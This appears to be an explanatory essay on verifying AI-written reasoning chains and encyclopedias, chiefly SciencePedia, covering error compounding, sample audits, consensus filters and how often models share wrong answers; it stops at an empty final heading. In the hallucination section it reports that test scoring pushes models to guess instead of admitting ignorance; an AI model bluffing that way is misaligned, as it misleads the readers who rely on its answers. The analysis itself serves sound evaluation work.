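# Checking long AI reasoning and AI-written scientific encyclopedias

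## What has to be checked, and why scale makes it hard

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. People now use these models to mass-produce reference works, including encyclopedias, knowledge bases and collections of mathematical proofs. *Inverse Knowledge Search over Verifiable Reasoning* (2025) describes SciencePedia, an encyclopedia that started with about 200,000 entries in mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and computation. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from a single unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) calls the release the largest demonstration so far of such checking on claims that no human had checked by hand.

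Models write far faster than experts can read, so the usual practice of having an expert read each article before publication no longer works. The possible replacements depend on how the text was produced.

### How a model writes a chain and an article

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Given a physics problem, a current model usually begins by writing a reasoning chain, the steps from the question to an answer. Papers call a lengthy one a long chain of thought. The number, formula or choice at the end is called the final answer, or in some papers the endpoint.

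Models get good at this through training, which doesn't have to check the individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one method. The company's first reasoning model wrote 16 attempts at each question. For mathematics, a simple program compared each final answer with the known one and rewarded a match, with a second reward for correct formatting. An attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then made high-scoring attempts more likely. Accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains grew longer, and the model went back over its own work more often. But a chain that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning received the same reward as a sound one.

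A model writes an article by the same process, starting from a topic instead of a question. It may write from model memory, meaning whatever it can state without looking anything up (called parametric knowledge in papers). Or it may use retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to write from.

Neither route ensures that a fluent sentence is true. Models learn grammar and tone very well because these follow patterns, but many facts follow none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. For any person, each of the 364 wrong dates looks as plausible as the right one. The paper proves that after its first round of training, a model will generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying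 statements as valid or invalid. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to write "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing improves its expected score.

Readers are poor at noticing a model's errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate from a model's explanations whether its answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, but the weakness is in the readers. Professional readers can also no longer treat complex prose as a sign of quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*,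 Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints and found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. Their detector of AI use is imperfect and publication is a rough measure of quality, but the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference.

### Four things to check

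A model might be asked how long a ball takes to fall 20 metres from rest. Distance equals half of g times the time squared, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared, so the time is the square root of 40/9.8, or 2.0 seconds. If the model leaves out the half, it gets 20/9.8 = 2.04 for the square of the time. If it then forgets to take the square root, it reports the same 2.0 seconds.

A checker who looks only at the final answer will pass this chain. This check is attractive because it takes little effort, but it requires a known answer. When there isn't one, a common substitute is answer consensus, which keeps a reasoning chain only if different models reach the same final answer. SciencePedia's chains were filtered this way. Consensus filters out mistakes that only one model makes, but it misses shared errors, which two or more models make in the same way, because comparing the models doesn't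 reveal them.

Going through the steps one by one does catch the missing half. That is the first wrong step, the earliest one that is false or does not follow, and graders look for it because later steps may follow perfectly well from a bad start. (A wrong step need not spoil the answer, as the ball shows, and researchers have measured how often it does.)

A third kind of check ignores the chain of reasoning and splits the finished text into claims. A claim, which some papers call an atomic fact, is one statement that can be true or false on its own. "The ball lands after 2.0 seconds" is a true claim, and "distance equals g times the time squared" is a false one. *FActScore* (2023) scores a text by the share of its claims that a chosen reference source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind this score: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim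 counts the same, and the source does not contradict itself. All three are questionable. For example, a wrong law of motion matters more than a wrong landing time, and *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. The score also ignores omissions, so a text that contains very little information can score well. Some claims are unverifiable, meaning that the evidence consulted neither supports nor contradicts them, and the score can change a lot depending on whether a grader counts them as errors or leaves them out.

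The last thing to check is whether the cited source supports the claim. This is separate from whether the claim is true, because a source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write cited reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. Those support figures are probably somewhat harsh, because the software assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, and a claim failed if the source didn't address it or the grader was unsure. The grader was a language model, which the team calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. Even so, a reader who clicks a link and finds a relevant page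 still has to check whether the page supports the claim.

Human authors also misrepresent their sources. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations in medical writing and found that 16.9% misrepresented their source in some way and 8.0% did so seriously, with no improvement over the decades. The two sets of numbers come from different kinds of text and different graders, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

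### Who can do the checking

An expert can in principle check all four, given time, access to the sources and an argument laid out clearly enough to follow. Often the argument isn't laid out that clearly. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) lists the steps involved: finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, testing whether the evidence supports the claim, and judging whether the method suited the question. Prose leaves most of this structure implicit, so each new reader has to reconstruct it.

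A model judge is a language model that grades text, usually text written by another model. It needs the text, clear instructions and preferably a reference answer or source to compare against. It is fast and cheap, but it can be wrong for the same reasons as the writer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that such judgments cannot reliably establish that a scientific result is valid. Because finding an error means searching a whole solution, while confirming a suspected error means looking at one spot, it proposes that models search for errors and experts rule on what they find. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), by Google researchers, is more hopeful about models as checkers. It describes a cryptography case in which a model, made to criticise its own output repeatedly, found a subtle flaw in an advanced proof. The two positions are compatible,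 since a judge that finds some real errors is useful even if its failure to find any is only weak evidence that a result is correct.

Proof-checking software, by contrast, needs a formal proof, written as code so that a program such as Lean can check every step. Within that code the check is about as strong as checks get, but somebody has to make sure that the code states what the author meant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) argues that this gap between code and meaning cannot be closed completely, because no algorithm can always tell when a translation from prose into code is unfaithful. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science* points out that fields outside mathematics also rely on unwritten rules about units, significance thresholds or how to draw a sample, and that a program cannot detect violations of rules it was never given.

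### The arithmetic of long chains

Small error rates add up quickly over a long argument. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the standard formula. If each of N steps fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is right only when every step is right, the chance of success is (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 200 steps it is 13%. For a 100-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, the model can make only about one error in every 2,000 steps.

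Besides independence, the calculation assumes that every step matters and that no error is later repaired. Real chains break both assumptions. The DeepSeek model would stop in the middle of a derivation, write "Wait" and start again. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* against applying the same formula to tokens, because only 5% to 10% of tokens matter much and the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If only 10 of the 100 steps were decisive, a 1% error rate would leave the answer right about 90% of the time. Their model combines other people's findings, though, and nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark. A step in a derivation also matters more than a token does.

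In an encyclopedia, an error that doesn't affect the answer still matters if the publisher prints the chain as an explanation, because readers will learn from the steps. The 37% figure is then a fair estimate of the share of such chains that contain no false step, provided the errors are independent.

### The arithmetic of scale

If an encyclopedia has 200,000 articles, SciencePedia's starting size, and each article contains 50 claims, there are 10 million claims to check. Even at a respectable error rate of 1%, 100,000 of them are false. A person who spends one minute on each claim needs about 167,000 hours to check them all, or 83 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A minute is also a short time to find a source, read the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim.

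Experts are already hard to get, even if a rich company could afford to hire 83 of them for a year. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects figures for scientific journals. Submissions to the publisher Elsevier grew from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. On one large submission system, scientists accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, a decline that began well before chatbots. Among scientists who report that AI saves them time, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

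Ma doubts that better models alone will fix this, partly because checking is harder to run in parallel than writing. That seems right for expert attention and for long arguments, but it is less convincing for short, separate claims, which model judges can grade by the million. Experts are still needed to find out how good those judges are.

### What a sample can show

Checking a random sample takes much less work than checking every claim. Suppose an expert checks 300 random claims and finds no errors. If 1% of all claims were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the expert can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. At a minute per claim, this takes five hours, and the calculation is practically the same for an encyclopedia of any size.

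An error rate just under 1% still allows for nearly 100,000 false claims among the 10 million, and the sample doesn't show where they are. There could be one in every second article, or they could fill 2,000 entirely false articles, all on drug doses. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checked claims with no errors found. If the checker misses half of all errors, finding none in the same 300 claims shows only that the rate is below about 2%.

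Semnani and colleagues based their Wikipedia estimate on a random sample of 700 facts. A model-based search tool flagged 44 as possible contradictions, and people confirmed 23. That gives the 3.3% estimate, with a margin of 1.7 points either way. It is a lower bound because the tool may have missed some. The reported rates varied widely by subject, at 17.7% for history articles and 5.6% for mathematics. Both are oddly high compared with the overall figure, so the ranking of subjects is probably more useful than the rates themselves.

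### A human baseline

The best-known attempt to count the errors in encyclopedias written by people is Jim Giles's *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in the journal Nature in December 2005. Nature's news staff chose scientific topics, took the entries on each from the websites of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica, and sent 50 pairs to experts without telling them which encyclopedia each entry came from. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and returned 42 usable reviews. From these, the staff counted 162 inaccuracies in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry against three. Only eight, four in each encyclopedia, were serious, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept. The worst entry was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, with 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica.

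In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Britannica demanded a retraction and complained that reviewers had received excerpts and stitched-together passages instead of whole articles. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and Nature then counted omissions against it. Britannica also objected that Nature had not checked its reviewers' assertions, had counted trivial and serious errors equally, and had called the two encyclopedias "close" when Wikipedia had a third more errors. Nature (2006) refused. It conceded that it had not checked the assertions, but replied that the reviewers had not known which encyclopedia they were reading, that it had used excerpts from both, and that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the points raised.

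Blind review makes the comparison fairer, because a mistaken reviewer was as likely to be unfair to one side as to the other. But a baseline needs the totals, and unchecked complaints could have inflated those for both sides. Taken at face value, and with the same assumed 50 claims per article, three or four inaccuracies would come to 6% or 8% of claims, well above the 1% in the calculation above. This conversion is crude, because some of the inaccuracies were omissions rather than false claims, and nobody counted how many claims the entries contained.

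## SciencePedia, an encyclopedia built from model reasoning

The researchers who built SciencePedia were more worried about what encyclopedias leave out than about the errors counted in the Nature comparison. In *Inverse Knowledge Search over Verifiable Reasoning*, 23 authors, mostly from Chinese universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing company DP Technology, argue that textbooks and encyclopedias print conclusions without their derivations because writing out every step would take people too long. They call the missing derivations the "dark matter" of knowledge. Readers who see only a conclusion have to trust whoever wrote it. They also miss links between fields, which often appear in the middle of a derivation and not in its result.

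The team doesn't think asking a model for an encyclopedia would help, because a model that learned from compressed text will write more compressed text. Instead, they had models solve a very large number of science problems, kept the reasoning chains, and then had a model write articles from them. The team argues that chains like these hardly exist on the internet, so a model that only imitates web text has almost no chance of producing one. A model also trained with rewards for right answers, like DeepSeek's, produces them routinely. This is a fair argument that the chains are new text, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

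The paper's main example is the instanton, a concept from quantum physics. In tunnelling, a particle in one of two valleys can turn up in the other without enough energy to climb the hill between them. An instanton is a path from one valley to the other that solves the equations of motion when time is treated as an imaginary number. Physicists use it to calculate how strongly the hill suppresses tunnelling.

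### Three million questions

The team picked about 200 undergraduate and graduate courses by hand and listed about 200 core topics for each. For every topic, a program named Socrates wrote about 100 prompts. One model wrote short outlines of problems, and another turned each outline into a specific question with an answer. That would make about 40,000 topics and 4 million prompts, but the paper reports about 3 million questions. These figures are rounded, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

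Socrates works backwards from the important results that university courses already list, because nobody can list all the axioms of science and then see what follows from them. The team reasons that if models derive all of these results, they will also cover the underlying principles. Socrates also asks for the same result at high school, undergraduate and graduate levels, so that the chains connect simple explanations with advanced ones.

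The prompts come in two kinds. "What and why" prompts require a model to explain a concept or derive a result, such as what energy and angular momentum mean for the path of an orbiting body. "How" prompts require applications, such as working out gravity on a hypothetical planet from the swing of a pendulum.

The paper introduces the instanton only at the search stage, so the question used here for the earlier stages is invented. Suppose a particle of mass 1 moves in the potential V(x) = ½(x² − 1)², which has valleys at x = −1 and x = 1. The question is what action the instanton joining them has. Tunnelling is rarer when the action is larger. The action is the integral of √(2V) between the valleys. Here √(2V) is 1 − x², and integrating that from −1 to 1 gives 4/3.

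### Screening and consensus

A separate model screens each question for scientific errors, false assumptions and unreasonable values before any attempt to solve it. For example, it should ideally catch an instanton question whose potential has only one valley. The screening removes about 5% of the questions. The paper gives no estimate of how many faulty ones get through.

At least two models from different providers then solve each question. If their final answers differ, the team throws out the question and its chains, even if one of the chains is correct. To make answers easy to compare, Socrates favours questions whose answer is a number, a formula, a piece of code or a multiple-choice selection.

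According to an appendix with software specifications, the model that generates a question also writes a solution, which the software can compare with a solver's. The paper doesn't specify whether the question writer can count as one of the two models. If it can, one of the supposedly independent answers comes from the model that wrote the question. The appendix also says the software can run code to check algorithmic steps in a solution. This is better evidence than a second model's opinion, but the paper doesn't give the share of chains checked this way.

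The paper also doesn't give an overall discard rate. The closest figure comes from a sample of physics questions, on which the models' success rate fell from about 70% for undergraduate problems to about 50% for graduate ones. The team presents this drop as a reason for having the filter. The paper doesn't define success, but if it means the share of questions that each model gets right, and the models err independently, then both would be right on 49% of the undergraduate questions and 25% of the graduate ones. The filter would therefore keep about half as large a share of the graduate material, and the encyclopedia would have the least to draw on for the topics that readers find hardest to look up elsewhere.

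### From a concept back to its derivations

SciencePedia's search engine takes a concept and finds reasoning chains that use it, rather than pages that state a fact, as an ordinary search engine would. The team calls this inverse knowledge search. The software expands the concept into related keywords, retrieves chains that contain them, and ranks the chains by relevance and by significance across disciplines.

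The team describes four groups of results for the instanton. The first is about tunnelling between two valleys, and the invented question belongs here. The second comes from particle physics, where instantons help explain the vacuum of the strong nuclear force and how the number of protons and neutrons could change. The third comes from cosmology and concerns Hawking radiation from black holes, and the fourth comes from pure mathematics and concerns four-dimensional spaces. A physics student who knows the first group may never have heard of the fourth. Showing readers these connections seems to be the most useful part of the project, and it doesn't require every chain to be perfect, since a reader can follow up a surprising connection in other sources.

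The list of entries comes from the same courses. A model picks about ten keywords for each of the 40,000 topics, and removing duplicates leaves about 200,000, each of which gets an article. For the article on the instanton, the software collects the chains that mention instantons. A model sorts them into explanations and applications, and a final model writes them up in two main sections. The team calls this writing system Plato. The 4/3 probably doesn't appear in the finished article, which keeps only a passage about tunnelling from that chain.

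Plato's default style imitates Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with plenty of intuition and few formulas, which is an odd choice for a project that set out to restore missing derivations. This would matter less if readers could open the chains behind each paragraph, but the specification for the article-writing tool lists the topic, the style guide, the language, the model's name and the text as output, with no field for the chains. The links may be stored elsewhere, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, write in *Bohrium + SciMaster*, a paper about the platform that hosts SciencePedia, that SciencePedia represents concepts with "explicit provenance and dependency structure".

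### The argument for reliability

The team argues that the chains can be trusted because training rewarded the models for right answers, so their chains should reflect real logical and causal links. The argument has some merit, since good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does, but such training doesn't check the steps.

The team then says that the chains end in answers that can be checked from outside. But SciencePedia's questions are newly generated and lack the independent answer key used in training, so their answers are checked against a second model's. The team calls both kinds of answer "verifiable", although agreeing with another model is a much weaker test than matching an answer known to be right.

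The team next argues that it is "statistically improbable" for several models to take different flawed paths and all arrive at the same correct answer. That may well be true, but without an answer key the filter can't determine whether the answer the models agree on is correct. It works only if two models rarely agree on the same *wrong* answer.

How often two models agree on a wrong answer depends on the type of question. If each model is right with probability p, the models err independently, and two wrong answers match with probability c, then the share of agreed answers that are right is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²c). For the graduate questions, p = 0.5. When the answer is a long formula, two wrong versions will seldom be identical, and if c = 2%, about 98% of the agreed answers are right. With four multiple-choice options and wrong choices spread evenly, c is one third, and only 75% are right.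 At the undergraduate success rate of 70%, that share would be 94%. The paper doesn't give the mix of question types. Real models also learn from much of the same text and make some of the same mistakes, and other researchers have measured how often this happens.

In the last and weakest step of the argument, the team infers that the chains are logically consistent if the models agree on the answer. One chain could wrongly describe the instanton as a particle that climbs over the hill very fast, then calculate the integral correctly and get 4/3. If the other model also gets 4/3, the false description passes the check. How often correct answers come from chains with wrong steps is an empirical question, studied in separate experiments, but it matters a lot here because an encyclopedia's readers need the description more than the number.

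### What agreement means for "explain why"

The "what and why" chains supply the core section of every article, and they are the hardest to check by consensus. Two good explanations of why angular momentum matters for an orbit may have hardly a sentence in common, and the paper doesn't describe how agreement between them is judged. Bad explanations may also agree because they share a popular misconception.

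Socrates could turn a question that asks for an explanation into a calculation, but then the models would be agreeing on the calculation, not the explanation. It could make the question multiple-choice, but that tests whether a model recognises a good explanation and makes the models more likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. Or a model judge could compare the two explanations, but then the filter would depend on a third model's judgment.

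Another problem with derivations is that when the question gives the result, both models will probably reach it even if their steps are wrong. One of the paper's own examples asks for a derivation of the equations of motion for an electron wave in a crystal and prints the equations in the question. The same can happen when the question doesn't give the result. For example, a model asked to derive the temperature of a black hole's radiation was almost certainly trained on text containing Hawking's formula. Since Socrates is designed to start from standard results, this may affect a good part of the collection.

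The team says it steered Socrates towards checkable answers, which should reduce the number of pure explanation questions. But if it steered hard, fewer of the chains are the kind of explanation the project set out to recover.

### Writing after the filter

The consensus filter checks the reasoning chains before the article is written. The final model then has to connect material from different fields, which the team describes as building "narrative bridges" between verified concepts. Those bridges are new sentences that were in none of the chains, so the filter can't have tested them. The model can also drop a condition. For example, the result 4/3 holds for one particular potential and a mass of 1, but a chatty article might easily present something like it as a general fact about instantons.

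A model tends to stay closer to the facts when it has relevant text to work from, and the team relies on this. But the pipeline has no second consensus step in which different models check the finished article.

### The evaluation

To test whether the chains help, the team generated articles on the same topics in six disciplines with and without retrieved chains, keeping the prompt otherwise essentially the same. GPT-5 then judged the articles for factual errors. The articles written with chains had about half the error rate and considerably more "knowledge points", meaning separate things a reader could learn.

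The two versions differ in only one thing, which is good practice and makes the result decent evidence that Plato writes better with the chains than with nothing. The result can't show that the consensus filter caused the improvement, because the team reports no comparison with unfiltered chains or ordinary textbook passages, either of which might have worked as well.

The paper also omits most of the details needed to work out the encyclopedia's error rate from "half". The text gives the size of the drop, but the rates themselves appear only in a bar chart. The paper reports no number of articles, no margin of error and no human check of GPT-5's judgments, and it doesn't specify whether the rate is per claim or per article. For the 10 million claims assumed earlier, a drop from 2% to 1% would leave 100,000 false ones, and a drop from 20% to 10% would leave a million.

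The two improvements also partly offset each other in the number of errors per article. An article with twice as many knowledge points and half the error rate per point contains just as many errors as before. The paper calls its measure "density", but the chart compares the number of points per article, and the text doesn't report whether the articles were equally long.

The judge, GPT-5, will miss errors that it shares with the writing model. If it misses the same share of errors in both versions, the ratio is unaffected and only the absolute rates are too low. But the consensus filter selects answers on which models agree, and a third model is more likely to accept those too, whether or not they are true. That could make the chains look more helpful than they are. A few experts could have settled how much this matters by checking a sample of GPT-5's verdicts.

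The team also offers a map of the encyclopedia as evidence. For each article, a model listed about ten keywords that the text refers to. An algorithm then sorted a network of 120,226 keywords into 7,454 small communities and arranged these in a hierarchy of 21 levels. Many links ran between communities, which the team takes as confirmation that SciencePedia captures connections between disciplines. The links do show that the articles often mention concepts from other fields, but not that the connections are correct, because false connections also add links to the map.

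### The transmon comparison

An appendix compares four articles about the transmon, a small superconducting circuit used as the basic unit, or qubit, in many quantum computers. The articles come from Wikipedia, the AI-generated Grokipedia, a model working alone, and the same model with SciencePedia's chains. The team chose the topic because the physics behind it had just won the 2025 Nobel Prize. The comparison is only an illustration, since it covers one topic and the people who built the system both picked the topic and graded the articles. But the appendix prints the articles, so anyone can check the team's commentary against them, and they only partly support it.

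The team finds the Wikipedia article accurate but compressed, the Grokipedia article a near-copy of it with newer figures, and the unaided model's article fluent but generic. It prefers its own article for its depth and specific applications. Some of this is clearly right, since SciencePedia's article names three ways a transmon loses energy and describes how physicists could use one to look for exotic particle-like states called Majorana modes, while the unaided model's article does neither.

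But the team also praises SciencePedia's article for an intuitive "charge reservoir" analogy, which explains why stray charges barely disturb a transmon. Only the *unaided* model's article uses that analogy. The team lists the cooling of tiny mechanical objects among the specific applications that set its article apart, but the unaided article also covers this. The unaided article discusses converting microwave signals into light and searching for axions, a candidate for dark matter, too, so calling it "generic" is a bit harsh.

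The unaided article wrongly says that an axion in a strong magnetic field turns into two photons instead of one. SciencePedia's article has a subtler problem. It explains that stray electrons called quasiparticles can drain a qubit's energy and gives this as the reason quantum computers must run near absolute zero. For transmons, that is only part of the reason. A typical transmon works at about 5 gigahertz, which corresponds to a temperature of roughly a quarter of a kelvin, so in warmer surroundings heat would excite the qubit even without quasiparticles. Even if two models agreed on every number in the underlying reasoning chains, that would not check this explanation.

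### Limits, corrections and later changes

The team acknowledges that SciencePedia largely leaves out the history of science and can't cover research newer than its models' training data. The team wants to fill these gaps by running textbooks and journal articles through the same process, and eventually to turn the chains into a formal network that machines can check.

The paper also expects errors in the generated encyclopedia, which it describes as a way around the "cold start" problem. A volunteer encyclopedia begins empty, which gives people little reason to visit or contribute. If models fill it first, experts can refine articles, validate derivations and correct mistakes. The paper refers readers to an appendix for details of how experts would do this. The appendix specifies tools that write articles, generate and solve problems, and run code, but no tool for experts to submit corrections.

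The only change noted in the January 2026 revision of *Inverse Knowledge Search over Verifiable Reasoning* is a corrected author name, but the description of SciencePedia has become more modest. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues called it "not a single source of truth" and left empirical checking to the literature, computer models and experiments elsewhere on the platform. They write that the community can contribute and others can review the contributions, but they don't report how many people have done so or what they corrected.

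Programs can now use the encyclopedia too. Bohrium's *SciencePedia Commands*, an undated documentation page, lists commands for searching it and fetching articles and knowledge graphs. Most requests cost money. Users can choose the language and writing style. This is convenient, but if the software generates a separate article for each language and style, an expert who fixes the English version may leave the same mistake in the Chinese one.

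No outside group appears to have published an audit of the articles. Even a small audit of 300 randomly chosen claims would give readers more information about the error rate than the published evaluation does.

Kun Chen, one of the paper's corresponding authors, has also been working on a different kind of knowledge base. Chen's slides for a July 2026 workshop, *从大语言模型到大知识模型* ("From large language models to large knowledge models"; Chen, 2026), describe about a billion scientific statements that software has extracted from papers. Each has a source, a confidence level and a reasoning chain. The system marks contradictions, such as the two conflicting measurements of how fast the universe expands (67.4 and 73.0 kilometres per second per megaparsec), instead of discarding them. Before weighing two lines of evidence, it checks whether they share premises. SciencePedia's consensus filter has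 no comparable check on whether two models are wrong for the same reason.

Chen also argues that once scientific statements are in formal form, their probabilities are objective and unique. That claim is too strong, because probability theory keeps the numbers consistent with one another, but somebody still has to choose the starting values. The system's online documentation, literature-sage's *查询论文对应的完整知识图谱* ("Query the complete knowledge graph for a paper"), warns developers not to show users the numbers attached to links in the graph as measures of credibility. It also describes how the system lists each paper's weak points next to its conclusions. The slides don't mention SciencePedia, and none of this fixes its existing articles. But when a statement is linked to a paper, a checker can at least consult that paper.

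## When two models agree, how often are they right?

The reliability of SciencePedia's filter depends on how often two models give the same wrong answer, and its builders published no figure for that rate. Other researchers have measured it, mostly on multiple-choice tests, where a program can easily check whether two models picked the same wrong option.

### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. It uses answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). Models picking wrong options at random would match 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, and 33% of the time on Helm,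 where all have four. The actual averages across pairs of models were 42% and 60%.

Models from the same company matched more often. But on Helm, sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points, while raising both models from average accuracy to one standard deviation above it added more than 13. So more accurate models share more errors, even when different companies built them, plausibly because they no longer make random mistakes and the questions they still miss have a wrong option that looks especially right.

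Many of these models are old, but newer ones behave similarly. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both answered a question about an image wrongly, they picked the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though questions that only one or two models missed may inflate that figure.

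Some answers counted as shared errors are correct. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley calls such cases exceptional, so they can't explain much of the 60%.

### What gets past the filter

The earlier estimate for SciencePedia assumed that models err independently. To drop that assumption, let r be the chance that both models are right, b the chance that both are wrong, and q the chance that two wrong answers match. The filter keeps a fraction r + bq of the questions, and a fraction bq/(r + bq) of the kept answers are wrong.

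At the success rates given in *Inverse Knowledge Search over Verifiable Reasoning* (70% for undergraduate questions, 50% for graduate ones), independent success would make r 0.49 and b 0.09 for undergraduate questions, and both 0.25 for graduate ones. The result then depends almost entirely on q:

| How often two wrong answers match (q) | Wrong share of kept answers, undergraduate | Wrong share of kept answers, graduate |
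|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 9% |
| 60% | 10% | 37.5% |

Some questions are hard for all models, so their successes aren't independent. This doesn't change the graduate column, because the overlap adds the same amount to r and b, and their ratio stays the same when they start out equal. In the undergraduate column, a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' failures raises r to 0.553 and b to 0.153, and with q at 60%, the wrong share rises from 10% to 14%.

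*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives joint results for two recent models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, so there is no need to assume that they fail independently. Out of 100 questions, both models solved 52 and neither solved 8. Given their separate totals of 88 and 56, independent failures would have left only about 5 unsolved by both. If two wrong answers match 60% of the time (q = 60%), 8.5% of the answers the models agree on would be wrong, compared with 6% if failures were independent. A question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right, so the models would fail more often in a filter that uses single attempts.

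*TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test about supporting students with challenging behaviour, reports all three quantities for a panel of 11 models. On 26.8% of the questions every model was right, and on 17.5% every model was wrong. On 40.3% of the questions they all missed, the models all chose the same wrong option. By the formula, when all 11 models agreed, they were wrong about 21% of the time. Experts probably disagree more about how to handle a difficult student than about physics, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. Still, anyone who saw 11 models agree would probably expect them to be wrong much less often.

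Better models have been found to share more of their errors, but this is less worrying because they also make fewer. If two models are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, only 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong, even if they give the same wrong answer whenever both fail. If they fail on exactly the same questions and always give the same wrong answers, keeping only the answers they agree on removes no errors, and 10% are wrong.

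### Numbers instead of options

The best defence of SciencePedia's filter is that the 60% figure comes from multiple-choice tests with four options. SciencePedia prefers answers that are numbers or formulas, and two models that make mistakes at different points in a long calculation will seldom reach the same answer, so its q could be much closer to 1%.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, so the true rate is probably below 0.6%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. When both models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, against an expected 27% to 38%, though each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions. On the AIME mathematics competition,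 where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, wrong answers were often scattered.

Multiple-choice tests also produce some agreement unrelated to the subject. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of a smaller version of GPT-4.1 fell from 50% to 29%, and both GPT-4.1 models picked option D too rarely, regardless of where the right answer was. The sample is small, but a shared bias against the last option would make wrong answers match more often. This bias can't affect questions without options.

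But free answers only make *chance* matches rare. Two models that both leave out the factor of one half in the falling-ball problem, and make no other mistake, will both report 1.4 seconds. The panel in *LLMs as a Jury* was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions. On one of them, all four models set up the accelerating phase of a rotation in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key has 3,536. A consensus filter can't detect this kind of error. On another, they gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole where the key has 11.44 kilojoules per gram, but it seems harsh to call that an error because it is the same quantity in another unit.

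*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions reworded without changing their meaning. Models were consistent but wrong on 7.5% of the questions with free numerical answers, compared with 5.4% of the multiple-choice ones. In 78% of the consistent-but-wrong cases, across both formats, a model gave the identical wrong answer to all three versions of the question. These results show that a model can repeat a wrong number across rewordings, but they don't give a value for q, because they measure one model's agreement with itself and the two formats used different questions.

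Free answers are also harder to get right, because a model can't guess from a list. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) removed the options from 79 GPQA questions. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the number of questions that every model missed rose from zero to 10. So removing the options raises b and lowers q. With those accuracies and independent failures, a larger share of the kept answers is still correct in the free format than in multiple choice with q at 60%, as long as fewer than about 17% of wrong free answers match. The match rate seems likely to be that low for calculations. SciencePedia's builders could check by running their filter on a few hundred questions with known answers.

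### Two models checking the same claim

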